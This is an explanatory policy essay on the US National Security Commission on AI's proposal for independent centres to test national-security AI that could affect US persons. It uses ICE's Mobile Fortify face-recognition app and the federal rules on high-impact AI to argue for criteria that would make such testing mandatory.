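# Independent testing centres for national-security AI that could affect US persons

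## The proposal for independent testing centres, and its terms

An independent testing centre for national-security AI is a standing organisation that tests AI systems for the intelligence, defence, homeland security and law enforcement agencies that plan to use them. It has its own staff, test data, computers and security clearances, and does not build or use the systems itself. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body, urged Congress to establish one or more such centres for systems that could affect "U.S. persons", roughly citizens and permanent residents.

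Face recognition at an airport is a typical case. The system may wrongly match a returning traveller to someone on a watchlist (a false positive), and the traveller may then miss a flight or spend the night in detention. Or it may fail to recognise someone on the list (a false negative), and an officer may let through a person the agency wanted to stop. A testing centre would measure how often each error happens, and to whom, before the agency relied on the system.

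### The commission

Congress created the NSCAI through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. James Langevin, the congressman who chaired the hearing on its final report, said that Congress had wanted a bipartisan effort across the whole of government (House Armed Services Committee, *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was the vice chairman. The commission voted unanimously for its final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). It could only advise, and it dissolved that October. The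 testing centres were one of more than 100 recommendations in the report, which ran to some 750 pages.

NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* names 15 commissioners, among them Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services. John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected to this make-up in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final* (2021). He argued that the commission had gone well beyond defence procurement into rules on AI that would affect everyone, and so should have had more members from human rights groups and civil society. The objection has some force on testing, because companies like these sell agencies the systems that a centre would test. It is weaker against the recommendation itself, which would have put those companies'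 products under outside scrutiny.

### The wording of the recommendation

The centres appear in Chapter 8 of the report, on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*, the web summary of that chapter, lists five steps for the government, and one of them is to develop and test systems so as to protect privacy and fairness. The testing centres belong to that step. The January 2021 draft of NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) deals with them in four sentences and a footnote, which come to the following:

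1. Third-party centres should test "national security-related AI systems that could impact U.S. persons".
2. A national laboratory, a university affiliated research center (UARC) or a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) could do the testing.
3. Testing should be mandatory for high-stakes systems and otherwise voluntary.
4. Some organisation, which the commission did not name, should issue guidance on the threshold above which an agency must go to a third party. The guidance should include criteria for the risk to privacy, civil liberties and civil rights.
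5. The centres would give agencies expertise that they lack in-house.

The first of these terms passed into the final report almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), a law firm's summary, quotes it. The final report's Appendix E, the *Funding Recommendation Table*, repeats it with two differences. The appendix says "center(s)", so a single centre would be enough, and it calls on Congress to establish them, whereas the January draft listed the centres among steps for the agencies to take. The second change matters because an agency that sets up its own outside tester can also close it or stop sending it work, and a statute makes both harder.

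The choice of hosts, the split between mandatory and voluntary testing, and the threshold are terms of the January draft. Anyone who wants to put them into a bill as the commission's final position should first compare them with the Chapter 8 Blueprint for Action in NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints*.

The commission wrote that FFRDCs, national laboratories and UARCs "could" host the centres, so these are suggestions. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* describes the FFRDCs that the department supports as private, non-profit organisations that exist to meet long-term research or engineering needs which neither the government nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. A university or non-profit company runs each FFRDC under a long-term contract, and a government sponsor oversees it. One example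 is the Aerospace Corporation's centre in California, sponsored by the Air Force. The *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2016) also includes Ames and Argonne, two national laboratories of the Department of Energy. A national laboratory may therefore already be an FFRDC, which makes the choice of hosts narrower than the three names suggest. A UARC is a university laboratory with a long-term defence contract, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University.

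A high-stakes system is one whose errors could seriously harm a person's liberty, rights or privacy. The NSCAI draft does not define the phrase, though the same chapter gives a refused visa, a place on the no-fly list and an arrest as examples of what an error can lead to. The commission wrote that agencies must accept some false positives and some false negatives if they are to deploy any AI system. A centre under this proposal could measure how many errors a system makes, but could not be expected to certify that it makes none.

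### Which people and which systems

A US person is a US citizen or a lawful permanent resident. Under surveillance law, the term also covers certain US companies and associations. A Brazilian engineer with a green card is a US person, but a cousin travelling with her on a tourist visa is not, even though the same airport camera photographs them both.

The word "could" extends the recommendation beyond systems that agencies aim at US persons. An intelligence agency may point a search tool only at foreign communications and still collect messages to and from Americans, and the commission's wording covers that tool. NSCAI notes that the intelligence agencies have long had rules to limit how much of US persons' data they collect, keep and share, and they would hardly need these rules if foreign intelligence never touched Americans. Read literally, however, the wording covers nearly all of these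 agencies' systems, since nearly all could affect an American, so mandatory testing would need a threshold to be practical.

Most visa applicants are not US persons, so a system that just screens them would fall under the recommendation only through its effects on someone else, such as an American spouse waiting for the applicant. Whoever drafts a centre's charter will have to decide whether such indirect effects count.

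The commission's phrase "national security-related" systems differs from the legal term "national security system", which comes from federal information-security law. The legal term covers information systems that are used for intelligence activities, national-security cryptology, or the command of military forces or weapons, that are critical to military or intelligence missions, or that handle classified information. A system for routine administration, such as payroll, does not qualify merely because a mission depends on it. In the wider sense that suits the commission's proposal, a national-security AI system is any AI system that an intelligence, defence, homeland security or law enforcement agency uses for a security purpose.

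The airport camera system, for example, belongs to the wider group but may well fall outside the legal term. Customs and Border Protection, the border agency within the Department of Homeland Security, uses it to compare travellers' faces with photographs for a security purpose, but it need not involve intelligence work, weapons or classified information. A statute that used the legal term could therefore leave out the systems that members of the public are most likely to encounter.

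### Third parties, installed software and cloud-based services

Third-party testing is testing by a body that neither built the system nor will use it. If a company sells face-recognition software to the border agency, neither the company's engineers nor the agency's privacy office, however strict, is a third party, because the company built the software and the agency will use it. A university laboratory that did not help build the software and will not use it would qualify. The commission's footnote on the threshold refers to a third-party "auditor". That term is looser, because an auditor may only read the records of tests that others ran, while a testing centre runs the system itself.

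The draft's passage on the centres doesn't specify whether an agency receives a system as installed software or as a cloud-based service, which is among the first things a tester needs to settle. Installed software is a copy of a program that the developer delivers to run on computers the agency or the tester controls. If the face-recognition company hands over its program and the border agency runs it on its own servers, a centre can ask for the same copy and test it on its own machines for as long as it likes. A cloud-based service stays on the provider's computers. For example, an analyst might send a recording of an intercepted phone call to a translation service and get English text back, without the agency holding the translation program. A centre can test that service only by sending it recordings too, and the provider may change it between tests without telling anyone, which is known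 as a silent update.

### The sum requested

The commission asked Congress for $1.2 million a year for the testing centres, starting in fiscal year 2022. The *Funding Recommendation Table* assigns the money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The table's notes describe all its figures as initial estimates. The request for the testing centres is the only one listed under Chapter 8.

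It is also one of the smallest in the table. The commission wanted $25 million, about 21 times as much, for NIST's AI testbed, a facility for trying out AI systems, which is listed under the chapter on emerging threats. The table doesn't connect the testbed with the centres, though a centre might have used it. The commission also requested $21.5 million for staff to lead on responsible AI inside the security agencies, with one lead and two assistants at each agency.

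The table does not break down the $1.2 million, but another line gives a rough idea of what it would buy. The commission wanted $3.3 million, including travel and administration, for an AI standards team of five people from NIST and one from each of six other departments and agencies. That is $300,000 a person, and at that rate $1.2 million would pay for four. Four people at NIST could draw up testing methods and supervise a laboratory's work, but they could not staff a centre that holds sensitive data, runs its own computers and tests systems for a dozen agencies. Perhaps the commission expected the host laboratories or the agencies to pay for the tests, but the table does not show whether it did, and a designer should not treat the figure as the budget of a working centre.

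Although NIST has a place in the plan, the centres would do different work from its existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced AI models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments before deployment, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Those tests concern the security of a company's model, whoever may later use it, whereas the NSCAI's centres would test a particular system that an agency uses on or about people. A language model might show no dangerous capability in CAISI's tests and still mistranslate a phone call in a way that puts an innocent person under suspicion.

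### The centre and the agency's own review

The commission intended the centres to add to the checks that agencies make themselves. The NSCAI draft lists two of these checks before the centres. Intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI should assess the risks to US persons while they design and develop a system, reduce those risks, and document any they accept. Each should also name an office, committee or team to review AI that will affect privacy, civil liberties or civil rights before the agency deploys it. The reviewers should be able to assess data, document models, and test how well a system's results fit its intended use. Wiley Rein's *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), another law firm's summary, confirms that both steps are in the final report.

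For the airport camera, the team buying the system might first assess the risk of wrong matches and record how much risk it will accept. The department's review office would then examine the data and run its own tests. If the system is above the threshold, a testing centre would also have to test it; otherwise, the department could choose whether to request a test. The department would then decide whether to deploy the system. The review office would keep checking it afterwards, because NSCAI wanted the office to monitor each system's compliance throughout its life. NSCAI warned that a machine-learning system that meets its requirements at first may stop meeting them in operation.

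The draft does not set the order of these stages, so the order given here is a reasonable reading of the proposal. A centre might test a system before the internal review, so that the reviewers can use its results, or afterwards, to check their conclusions. The draft also has no rule for cases where the office approves a system but the centre finds it inadequate. An agency would have to submit a high-stakes system for testing, but the draft would not require it to act on a bad result.

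## Why an agency might need an outside tester

The NSCAI wanted every agency to review its own AI systems, so the case for a testing centre depends on what those reviews would miss. An agency that buys an AI system may employ nobody able to test it. The company that built the system and the officials who want to use it both gain from a good result, so neither has much reason to look for problems. Journalists and academics might look harder, but secrecy prevents them from examining the system. People the system misjudges often never learn that AI was involved, so they seldom complain. Many agencies have these problems, so a single centre could serve them all.

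Some of these steps are better supported than others. Most of the evidence is about the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), because its inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, have both examined its use of AI. The most complete record concerns a face-recognition app that immigration officers began using in 2025.

### Mobile Fortify

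Mobile Fortify is a phone app for officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people inside the country. It became public in June 2025, when the news outlet 404 Media reported a leaked email in which ICE told officers to use the app on people they could not identify, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to a matching service that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingers, and the app compares the prints with the government's largest biometric database.

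CBP had previously used this kind of technology mainly at ports of entry. A traveller at passport control stands still in front of a fixed camera and usually has a passport to compare with the picture. A person whom officers stop in the street may be moving, half turned away or in shadow. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. The more faces a system searches, the more likely it is to find a stranger who looks similar.

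The app falls within the commission's wording because it could affect US persons. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes a DHS document in which the department accepts that an officer may photograph US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

ICE started using the app on 20 May 2025, according to DHS's public inventory of its AI systems. ICE states in the same inventory that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the app's models, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). ICE relies on CBP for them. In January 2026, eight months after ICE started using the app, DHS listed an independent evaluation and an impact assessment as still under way, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site. The department had also not yet developed a fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant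 harm.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE was using the Mobile Fortify app in ways CBP "never intended or tested" (*You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*). The committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* says the app was "still in beta" when ICE sent it into the field. Both claims come from political opponents, but WIRED reviewed DHS records and also concluded that the app was not designed to identify people reliably in the street, as quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*. CBP may well have tested its matching service for airports, but DHS's own inventory shows that ICE did not wait for an independent evaluation.

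In February 2025, before the launch, officials completed a short privacy review form that sets out what data the app collects, who may use it and how long DHS keeps the pictures. The form called for a full privacy impact assessment, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025). ICE published no separate assessment for the app and pointed to one from 2019. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* explains that the 2019 assessment covers the biometrics of people ICE already knows, not strangers in the street. Neither the form nor the 2019 assessment measures how often the app gives a wrong name.

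Few errors are documented, and none proves that the app wrongly matched a known US person. In the clearest case, in Oregon in 2025, the app returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites a CBP official's testimony for this. It is not clear that she was a US person. EPIC cites a report that officers wrongly judged a US citizen deportable based on a biometric match, but does not name the app. ProPublica counted more than 170 citizens whom immigration agents detained during 2025, according to Common Dreams, but did not tie the count to face recognition.

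A lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago describes several more cases in which agents allegedly scanned US citizens. In one, agents handcuffed a Chicago man, Jesus Gutierrez, after he told them he was a citizen but had no identification with him (Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*). The complaint about his treatment concerns the stop and the scan, and doesn't depend on a wrong match.

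In response to critics, DHS told The Washington Post that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight" with "strict limits" on data access and use, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. It told 404 Media that it would not confirm or deny its methods. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, denied that agents had arrested or detained any American citizens. By June 2026, ICE stated in its inventory entry that it had set up sufficient monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, but EconoTimes notes that the entry includes no monitoring results or performance rate.

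Those replies don't show how accurate the app is. WIRED estimates that ICE has used it more than 100,000 times. If it named the wrong person once in every 1,000 uses, it would have misidentified about 100 people; at once in every 100, about 1,000. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer. ICE has nevertheless told lawmakers that a match is a "definitive" determination of someone's status and should be trusted over a birth certificate. According to EPIC, CBP, which runs the matching service, does not treat matches as definitive.

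### Expertise and incentives

The claim that agencies lack expertise has some support. The NSCAI draft lists shortages of digital staff among the government's technical weaknesses. In February 2024 GAO reported on the AI that DHS used for cybersecurity. The department had listed two such systems, but one was not AI and had been included because nobody checked the entries. DHS had also not ensured that the other system's data were reliable. Two systems are a small sample, but a department that cannot identify which of its products are AI will struggle to test them.

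Lack of expertise is a weaker argument for outside testing of face recognition, however. DHS funds the Maryland Test Facility, which runs scenario tests of complete systems, using people and equipment in a simulated place of use. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) recommends the facility as a model for other agencies and describes DHS as the only agency known to test the technology in this way. DHS therefore already had some of the government's best testers when it fielded Mobile Fortify, but in practice nothing made ICE wait for a test result. The argument is stronger for agencies without such a facility, and for AI that doesn't involve faces, such as translation or risk scores.

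At the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, the same commission found no comprehensive data on how accurate face recognition is in actual police work. Parts of the department had also not finished the risk assessments due by April 2026, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Outsiders, and perhaps the department itself, therefore do not know whether the FBI's tools work well or badly.

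Incentives are harder to document, because officials rarely write down that they would prefer not to know. The best evidence is what DHS did when rules on testing began to apply. The White House budget office requires safeguards, including testing before deployment, for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. It told agencies to stop using any such system that did not comply by 3 April 2026. DHS updated its AI inventory about three months later, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the old and new versions. CBP had removed an identity app for travellers from the high-impact group without giving a reason, and had deleted the safeguards it had listed for the app. ICE had moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, which can exempt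 a system from the minimum safeguards, although the reader had been in operation since September 2025.

There may be innocent reasons for both changes. The same update also shows agencies correcting themselves. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact, and ICE retired its Hurricane Score, an algorithm that rated from one to five how likely a person was to abscond while an immigration case was pending.

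Hurricane Score had been in use since February 2019, though, and it had a flaw that a tester could have looked for at the start. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, explains that the algorithm counted how closely ICE was already supervising a person. Closer supervision raised the score, and a higher score could justify even closer supervision. A tester could check for this by giving the algorithm two files that differ only in the level of supervision and comparing the scores. ICE's own staff could have done that too, but an outside tester has no programme to defend if the scores differ.

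Internal reviewers may also approve systems while they still have doubts. Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* summarises a critical report citing documents that show DHS conditionally approved face-recognition tools despite questions about whether their testing was adequate. The conditions may have been sensible in each case, but an internal reviewer has to press any doubts against colleagues who want the tool, while an outside tester does not work for those colleagues.

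### Secrecy and the people affected

Secrecy is the reason with the strongest evidence. ICE operated about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to government records that Mackler describes. The DHS inspector general found that the department had left 66 uses of AI out of its public reporting without a formal justification, although they were on its internal inventory, according to EconoTimes. FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* reports that the FBI's head of AI put the bureau's approved uses at 139, more than double the number in its public inventory.

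Even when an agency lists a system, the public record of it can be inconsistent. The DHS inventory of January 2026 described a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the later version says the tool's start date was June 2025. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. CBP did better. Its internal records showed 62 active systems, and its public page now lists roughly 60.

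Agencies have legitimate reasons to keep some systems secret. The case for a centre is that when the public cannot examine a tool, someone with a security clearance should do so on its behalf. The centre therefore needs clearances and a right of access. An ordinary university laboratory without them could not examine secret systems either.

People affected by a system are poorly placed to report its errors, more so with some systems than others. US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses a text-analysis tool to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny. According to training materials that Mackler cites, the agency does not tell applicants when the tool has flagged them, and officers need special permission to raise its findings in an interview. An applicant who is wrongly flagged therefore does not know there is anything to contest. Most applicants are not US persons, but the tool also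 monitors the lawyers and others who prepare the applications, many of whom presumably are US persons.

DHS does not let anyone decline a Mobile Fortify scan, and it keeps the photograph for 15 years whether or not the app finds a match. The person scanned at least sees the phone, but may not learn which name the app returned or whether the officer relied on it. Nobody complains about a false negative, because a person whom the app fails to recognise walks away. A centre that runs trials on people whose identities it already knows can count both false matches and false negatives without waiting for complaints.

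### One centre for several agencies

A shared testing centre makes sense where agencies share a system. With Mobile Fortify, for example, CBP runs the matching service and ICE officers use it. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched a related app for state and local police who help enforce immigration law. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes further plans to give local police the federal technology, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a report that more than 1,000 state and local agencies could receive it. A small sheriff's office cannot test a system that searches a federal database, but one test of the common matching service would be useful to all the agencies that rely on it.

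The saving is limited because results from a well-lit airport hall do not apply to a roadside at night, so each setting may need its own trials even when the software is the same. The agencies would share staff, equipment and experience from similar tests rather than results. Demand for these is growing. Federal agencies reported more than doubling their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

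### Objections and replies

An agency has to work without a system while it is being tested. In its draft, the NSCAI warned that failing to use AI would leave service members more vulnerable and that delay would push the risk onto the next generation. It also called for rigorous testing and repeated a basketball coach's advice to "be quick, but don't hurry". If ICE had waited for the independent evaluation of Mobile Fortify, it would have gone without the system for at least eight months, unless the evaluation had gone faster because officers were waiting for it. A small pilot reduces the loss by letting a few officers use the system while the centre tests it. But an agency can call almost anything a pilot, as ICE's licence-plate reader shows, so a charter should fix a pilot's size and end date in advance.

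Cost is a serious objection if the centre has to test many systems. DHS alone has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI. Suppose testing each one takes three specialists a month, which is probably optimistic for a trial with human volunteers. One round would take 150 months of work, and the four people whom the NSCAI's $1.2 million might pay for would need more than three years to finish it, even without retesting anything. The centre could reduce the cost by testing fewer systems and using existing facilities, such as the one in Maryland that DHS already pays for. Untested systems also cost money when an agency detains the wrong person and has to defend a lawsuit. Whether testing is cheaper overall depends on how often the systems go wrong, which the agencies haven't measured.

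An agency might also fear that a centre would leak its methods. Test results for a watchlist camera would include the angles, lighting or disguises that defeat it, which a person on the watchlist could use to avoid detection. Every additional organisation that holds such results is another target for spies and hackers. Clearances, secure rooms and a short public summary in place of the full report reduce this risk but do not remove it. Information can also get out without a testing centre, as it did when leaked emails and records requests revealed much of what the public knows about Mobile Fortify. On balance, the objection is a reason to restrict who sees the detailed results and, for the most sensitive systems, perhaps to test on the agency's own premises.

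An agency's privacy office, AI officers and inspector general know its work better than an outsider would, but most of these bodies examine documents and procedures rather than test systems. An outside centre's tests would therefore not usually repeat their work. GAO found in February 2026 that the DHS inventory contained the required information, but did not establish that any system in it was accurate. The inspector general's audit of early 2025 found that DHS had issued guidance and set up working groups, but had not done enough to show that its systems complied with the rules, including those on documenting tests. The inspector general warned that, without better governance, the department's AI was more likely to "infringe upon the safety and rights of the American people" (Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*). Testing would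 be duplicated where a good facility such as the one in Maryland had already tested the same system under the same conditions, but the centre could then check the earlier work and accept it.

A good test result can also mislead. Officials may take a pass under one set of conditions as permission to use the system under others, and an officer who hears that a laboratory approved an app may trust it over a person's documents. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights points out that NIST's face recognition tests are voluntary and take place in a laboratory, so they do not show how a system performs once deployed, and that error rates differ between demographic groups. Instead of issuing a plain pass, a centre can report error rates for a named version, a named use and stated conditions, with the result lapsing when any of these changes. Some officials will still read only the headline, but officials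 can be overconfident without a testing centre too. ICE called Mobile Fortify's matches definitive while its evaluation was still unfinished.

The last objection is legal, and better testing cannot answer it, because an agency can use an accurate system unlawfully. Illinois and Chicago argue that Congress allowed immigration officers to collect biometrics inside the country only after removal proceedings have begun, and that ICE instead scans people first and looks for a reason to hold them afterwards. If they are right, a version of Mobile Fortify that never made a mistake would be just as unlawful. It might do more harm, because agents could use it more widely. Bloomberg reported that they have already used face recognition on American protesters. A favourable accuracy report could then make an unlawful practice look respectable.

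Courts and Congress decide whether a use is lawful, and a laboratory is not qualified to do so. The centre can still avoid appearing to endorse a use that may be unlawful. Before it accepts a system, it could require the agency to state in writing what the system is for, on whom officers will use it and which law permits this. It could then attach that statement to the results, with a note that it tested the system's performance and did not review the legal claim. It can also establish facts that a court may need, such as whether the software deletes a photograph when the agency says it does.

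## Deciding which systems must be tested

The NSCAI wanted testing to be mandatory for high-stakes systems, but left another body to define which systems qualify. The criteria will need to be questions that an official can answer from a system's paperwork, because the decision comes before any test. They must also produce a list short enough for a centre to work through. In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active high-impact uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), and FEDagent reports nine more at the FBI. That total of 60 leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which do not have to publish such lists.

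### The rules that already sort federal AI

The closest thing to a ready-made threshold is the definition of high-impact AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually cited as M-25-21. Under that definition, officials must still judge what counts as a "principal basis" for a decision and what counts as a significant effect.

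The memorandum also lists purposes for which OMB presumes that AI is high-impact. In law enforcement, these include biometric identification, social media monitoring and risk assessments of individuals. Outside law enforcement, they include searching for one face among many in publicly accessible spaces, assessing the risk of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, and translating for an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision. This list is easier to apply because officials are more likely to agree on whether a system searches for faces in a public place than on whether its effects are significant.

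M-25-21 requires an agency to test each high-impact system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor its performance and train its operators. The agency must also provide a fail-safe where practicable and a human review or appeal where appropriate. An independent reviewer must check the impact assessment, but this reviewer works for the same agency and counts as independent if they had no part in developing the system. M-25-21 therefore doesn't require agencies to send any system to a third party.

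OMB's AI rules exclude AI that forms part of a national security system. OMB also exempted the intelligence agencies from the rules for high-impact AI, though it encouraged them to follow the practices. The Defense Department must apply the high-impact rules to its systems that are not national security systems, but need not list them individually.

Until June 2026, a second set of rules covered most of what OMB's rules leave out. President Biden's White House issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* in October 2024 as a companion to the then-current civilian rules. It banned some uses and defined a group of high-impact uses, including deciding a person's immigration classification, according to DataGuidance. Agencies had to assess the risks of these systems, test them in a realistic context, train the operators, ensure human oversight and make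 an inventory every year.

President Trump withdrew the framework on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the Biden memorandum that the framework accompanied, "and associated guidance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent list of bans, high-impact uses and minimum practices. NSPM-11 does order OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems, to issue an AI policy by 3 September that is as close to M-25-21 as appropriate. There was no public sign of the policy by early December, although the committee may have sent it to agencies without publishing it.

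M-25-21, by contrast, is still in force, and in August 2026 the government's personnel agency was advising departments on how to apply it. The largest group of systems that now falls between the two is AI inside national security systems, such as tools that search or translate intercepted messages. Agencies still have their own policies for these, including the intelligence community's ethics principles, and NSPM-11 directs them in general terms to test AI and obey privacy law, but none of these sets a public threshold. A smaller group is intelligence agencies' administrative systems, such as a program that screens job applicants. These are usually not national security systems, but the agencies are still exempt from the high-impact practices.

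The same software can count as a national security system in one agency and not in another. ICE rates its translation tool for immigration interviews as high-impact, so M-25-21 applies in full. An intelligence agency that used the tool on intercepted phone calls would not have to follow any of the memorandum's practices. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) keeps the statutory definition of a national security system, but orders a working group to determine which civilian agencies' systems meet it. An agency unsure whether its system qualifies has some reason to claim the label, since it removes the duties in M-25-21. A testing centre would do better to ignore the label when deciding whether to test a system, and use it only to decide which clearances the testers need.

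### Five criteria

Severity of harm should count most. The guidance could name the actions that an error may lead to, instead of asking officials to grade harm as serious or moderate. A reasonable first list would include arrest, detention, deportation, refusal of entry or boarding, a place on a watchlist, the start of surveillance, and the loss of a job or security clearance. Whether a harm can be undone helps to decide what else to include. An airline can rebook a traveller who misses a flight, but nobody can give back three weeks in detention, and an agency that has passed a false suspicion to a foreign police force may never get it removed from their files. The official should consider the worst plausible error, because a typical one at an airport may delay the traveller by only ten minutes.

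The number of US persons affected helps identify systems that do a little harm to many people. If airport cameras check 100,000 US travellers a day and wrongly send one in 1,000 to a second interview, that is 100 people a day, or more than 36,000 a year. But the number is a poor test on its own, because a tool that picks out only 40 people a year for arrest is still high-stakes. The count should also include people who never come into contact with the system. When Mobile Fortify returns the wrong person's name, that person's record may then show an encounter with immigration officers. The app searches so many faces that this error could affect far more people than officers will ever scan.

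The hardest criterion to apply is how far officials rely on a system's output, and much of the argument about M-25-21 concerns it. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports the Office of Personnel Management's advice that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting it. On this reading, most AI that evaluates job applicants is not high-impact. OPM has a point, because if every tool that informs a decision counted, a centre would have to test search engines. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without making the decision. OMB itself says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

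A threshold that exempted every system with a human somewhere in the process would exempt almost everything. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found at least 58 DHS projects whose descriptions mentioned automation, but DHS listed only one as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention. Agencies that could all say a human reviews the output also differ widely in what that person does with it. When there is a problem with a face match, CBP and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) check the person's identity documents, according to EPIC (2025), whereas ICE has called its matches definitive.

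It would be better to ask whether the official has independent evidence that could support a different answer, and enough time to use it. An analyst can check a translation from Pashto if she speaks the language and has the recording, but not if she has only the English summary. If the system is already in use, the agency can also report how often officials overrule it. A rate near zero could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking, and testing is needed to tell which. Human review does not catch false negatives, because officials review only the alerts the system produces.

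People who learn of a decision and can contest it will expose some errors without a testing centre. The case for testing first is stronger when they are less able to do this. Under M-25-21, an agency must offer an appeal only after it has classified a system as high-impact, and only when appropriate. DHS wrote that an appeal process was "not applicable" to Answer Engine, a TSA screening tool. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the tool could lead to somebody being detained or losing the freedom to travel. When setting its threshold, a centre should count the lack of an appeal process as a reason to test a system.

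The last criterion is whether the system uses data about US persons that an agency collected incidentally, while targeting somebody else. M-25-21 has no such test. These people have a strong claim to protection, because no one suspected them of anything and they will probably never know that the agency has their messages. But if meeting this criterion were enough to require testing, nearly every foreign-intelligence tool would have to be tested. The official should instead use it to decide whether a system affects US persons at all, and then use severity to decide whether the effect is serious enough. The official should not demand an exact count of the people affected, since analysts might have to open more private messages to produce one.

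These criteria could form a rule like the following. Testing is mandatory if a system's output could influence a decision about a US person, including someone whose data the agency collected incidentally, and if either condition holds:

1. A wrong output could contribute to an action on the list of serious harms. The agency can escape this condition only by showing that an official checks every output against independent evidence before acting.
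2. A wrong output could cause only lesser harm, but the system exposes more than a fixed number of US persons to it each year. The number is lower where they cannot learn of the error and contest it.

The fixed number is a policy choice and depends partly on the centre's capacity. A new centre might start with a high number and lower it as it hires staff.

### Three systems sorted

Applied to an airport face matcher, a tool that translates and summarises foreign intercepts, and a program that forecasts demand for helicopter parts, the rule gives these results:

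| | Face matcher | Intercept tool | Parts forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible error affecting liberty, rights or privacy | Detention as someone on a watchlist | Surveillance of an innocent person | None |
| US persons exposed | Every US traveller who passes the camera | Unknown, through incidental collection | None |
| Can an official check the output? | Partly, against a passport | Rarely, without knowing the language | Yes, by inspecting the part |
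| Can the person contest it? | Yes, but only once stopped | No | Not relevant |
| Status under M-25-21 | High-impact | Excluded | Depends on the risk to safety |
| Third-party test | Mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |

The passport is a good safeguard when the camera only has to confirm that a traveller is its owner. It is weaker when the system searches a watchlist, because an officer who trusts the match may take a different name in the passport as evidence of a false identity. Because officers check documents only when they notice a problem, the agency could not claim that they check every output. CBP already lists its traveller-matching systems as high-impact, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. ICE's use of them through Mobile Fortify would need a separate entry, because the people, the setting and the officers' reliance on the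 match all differ.

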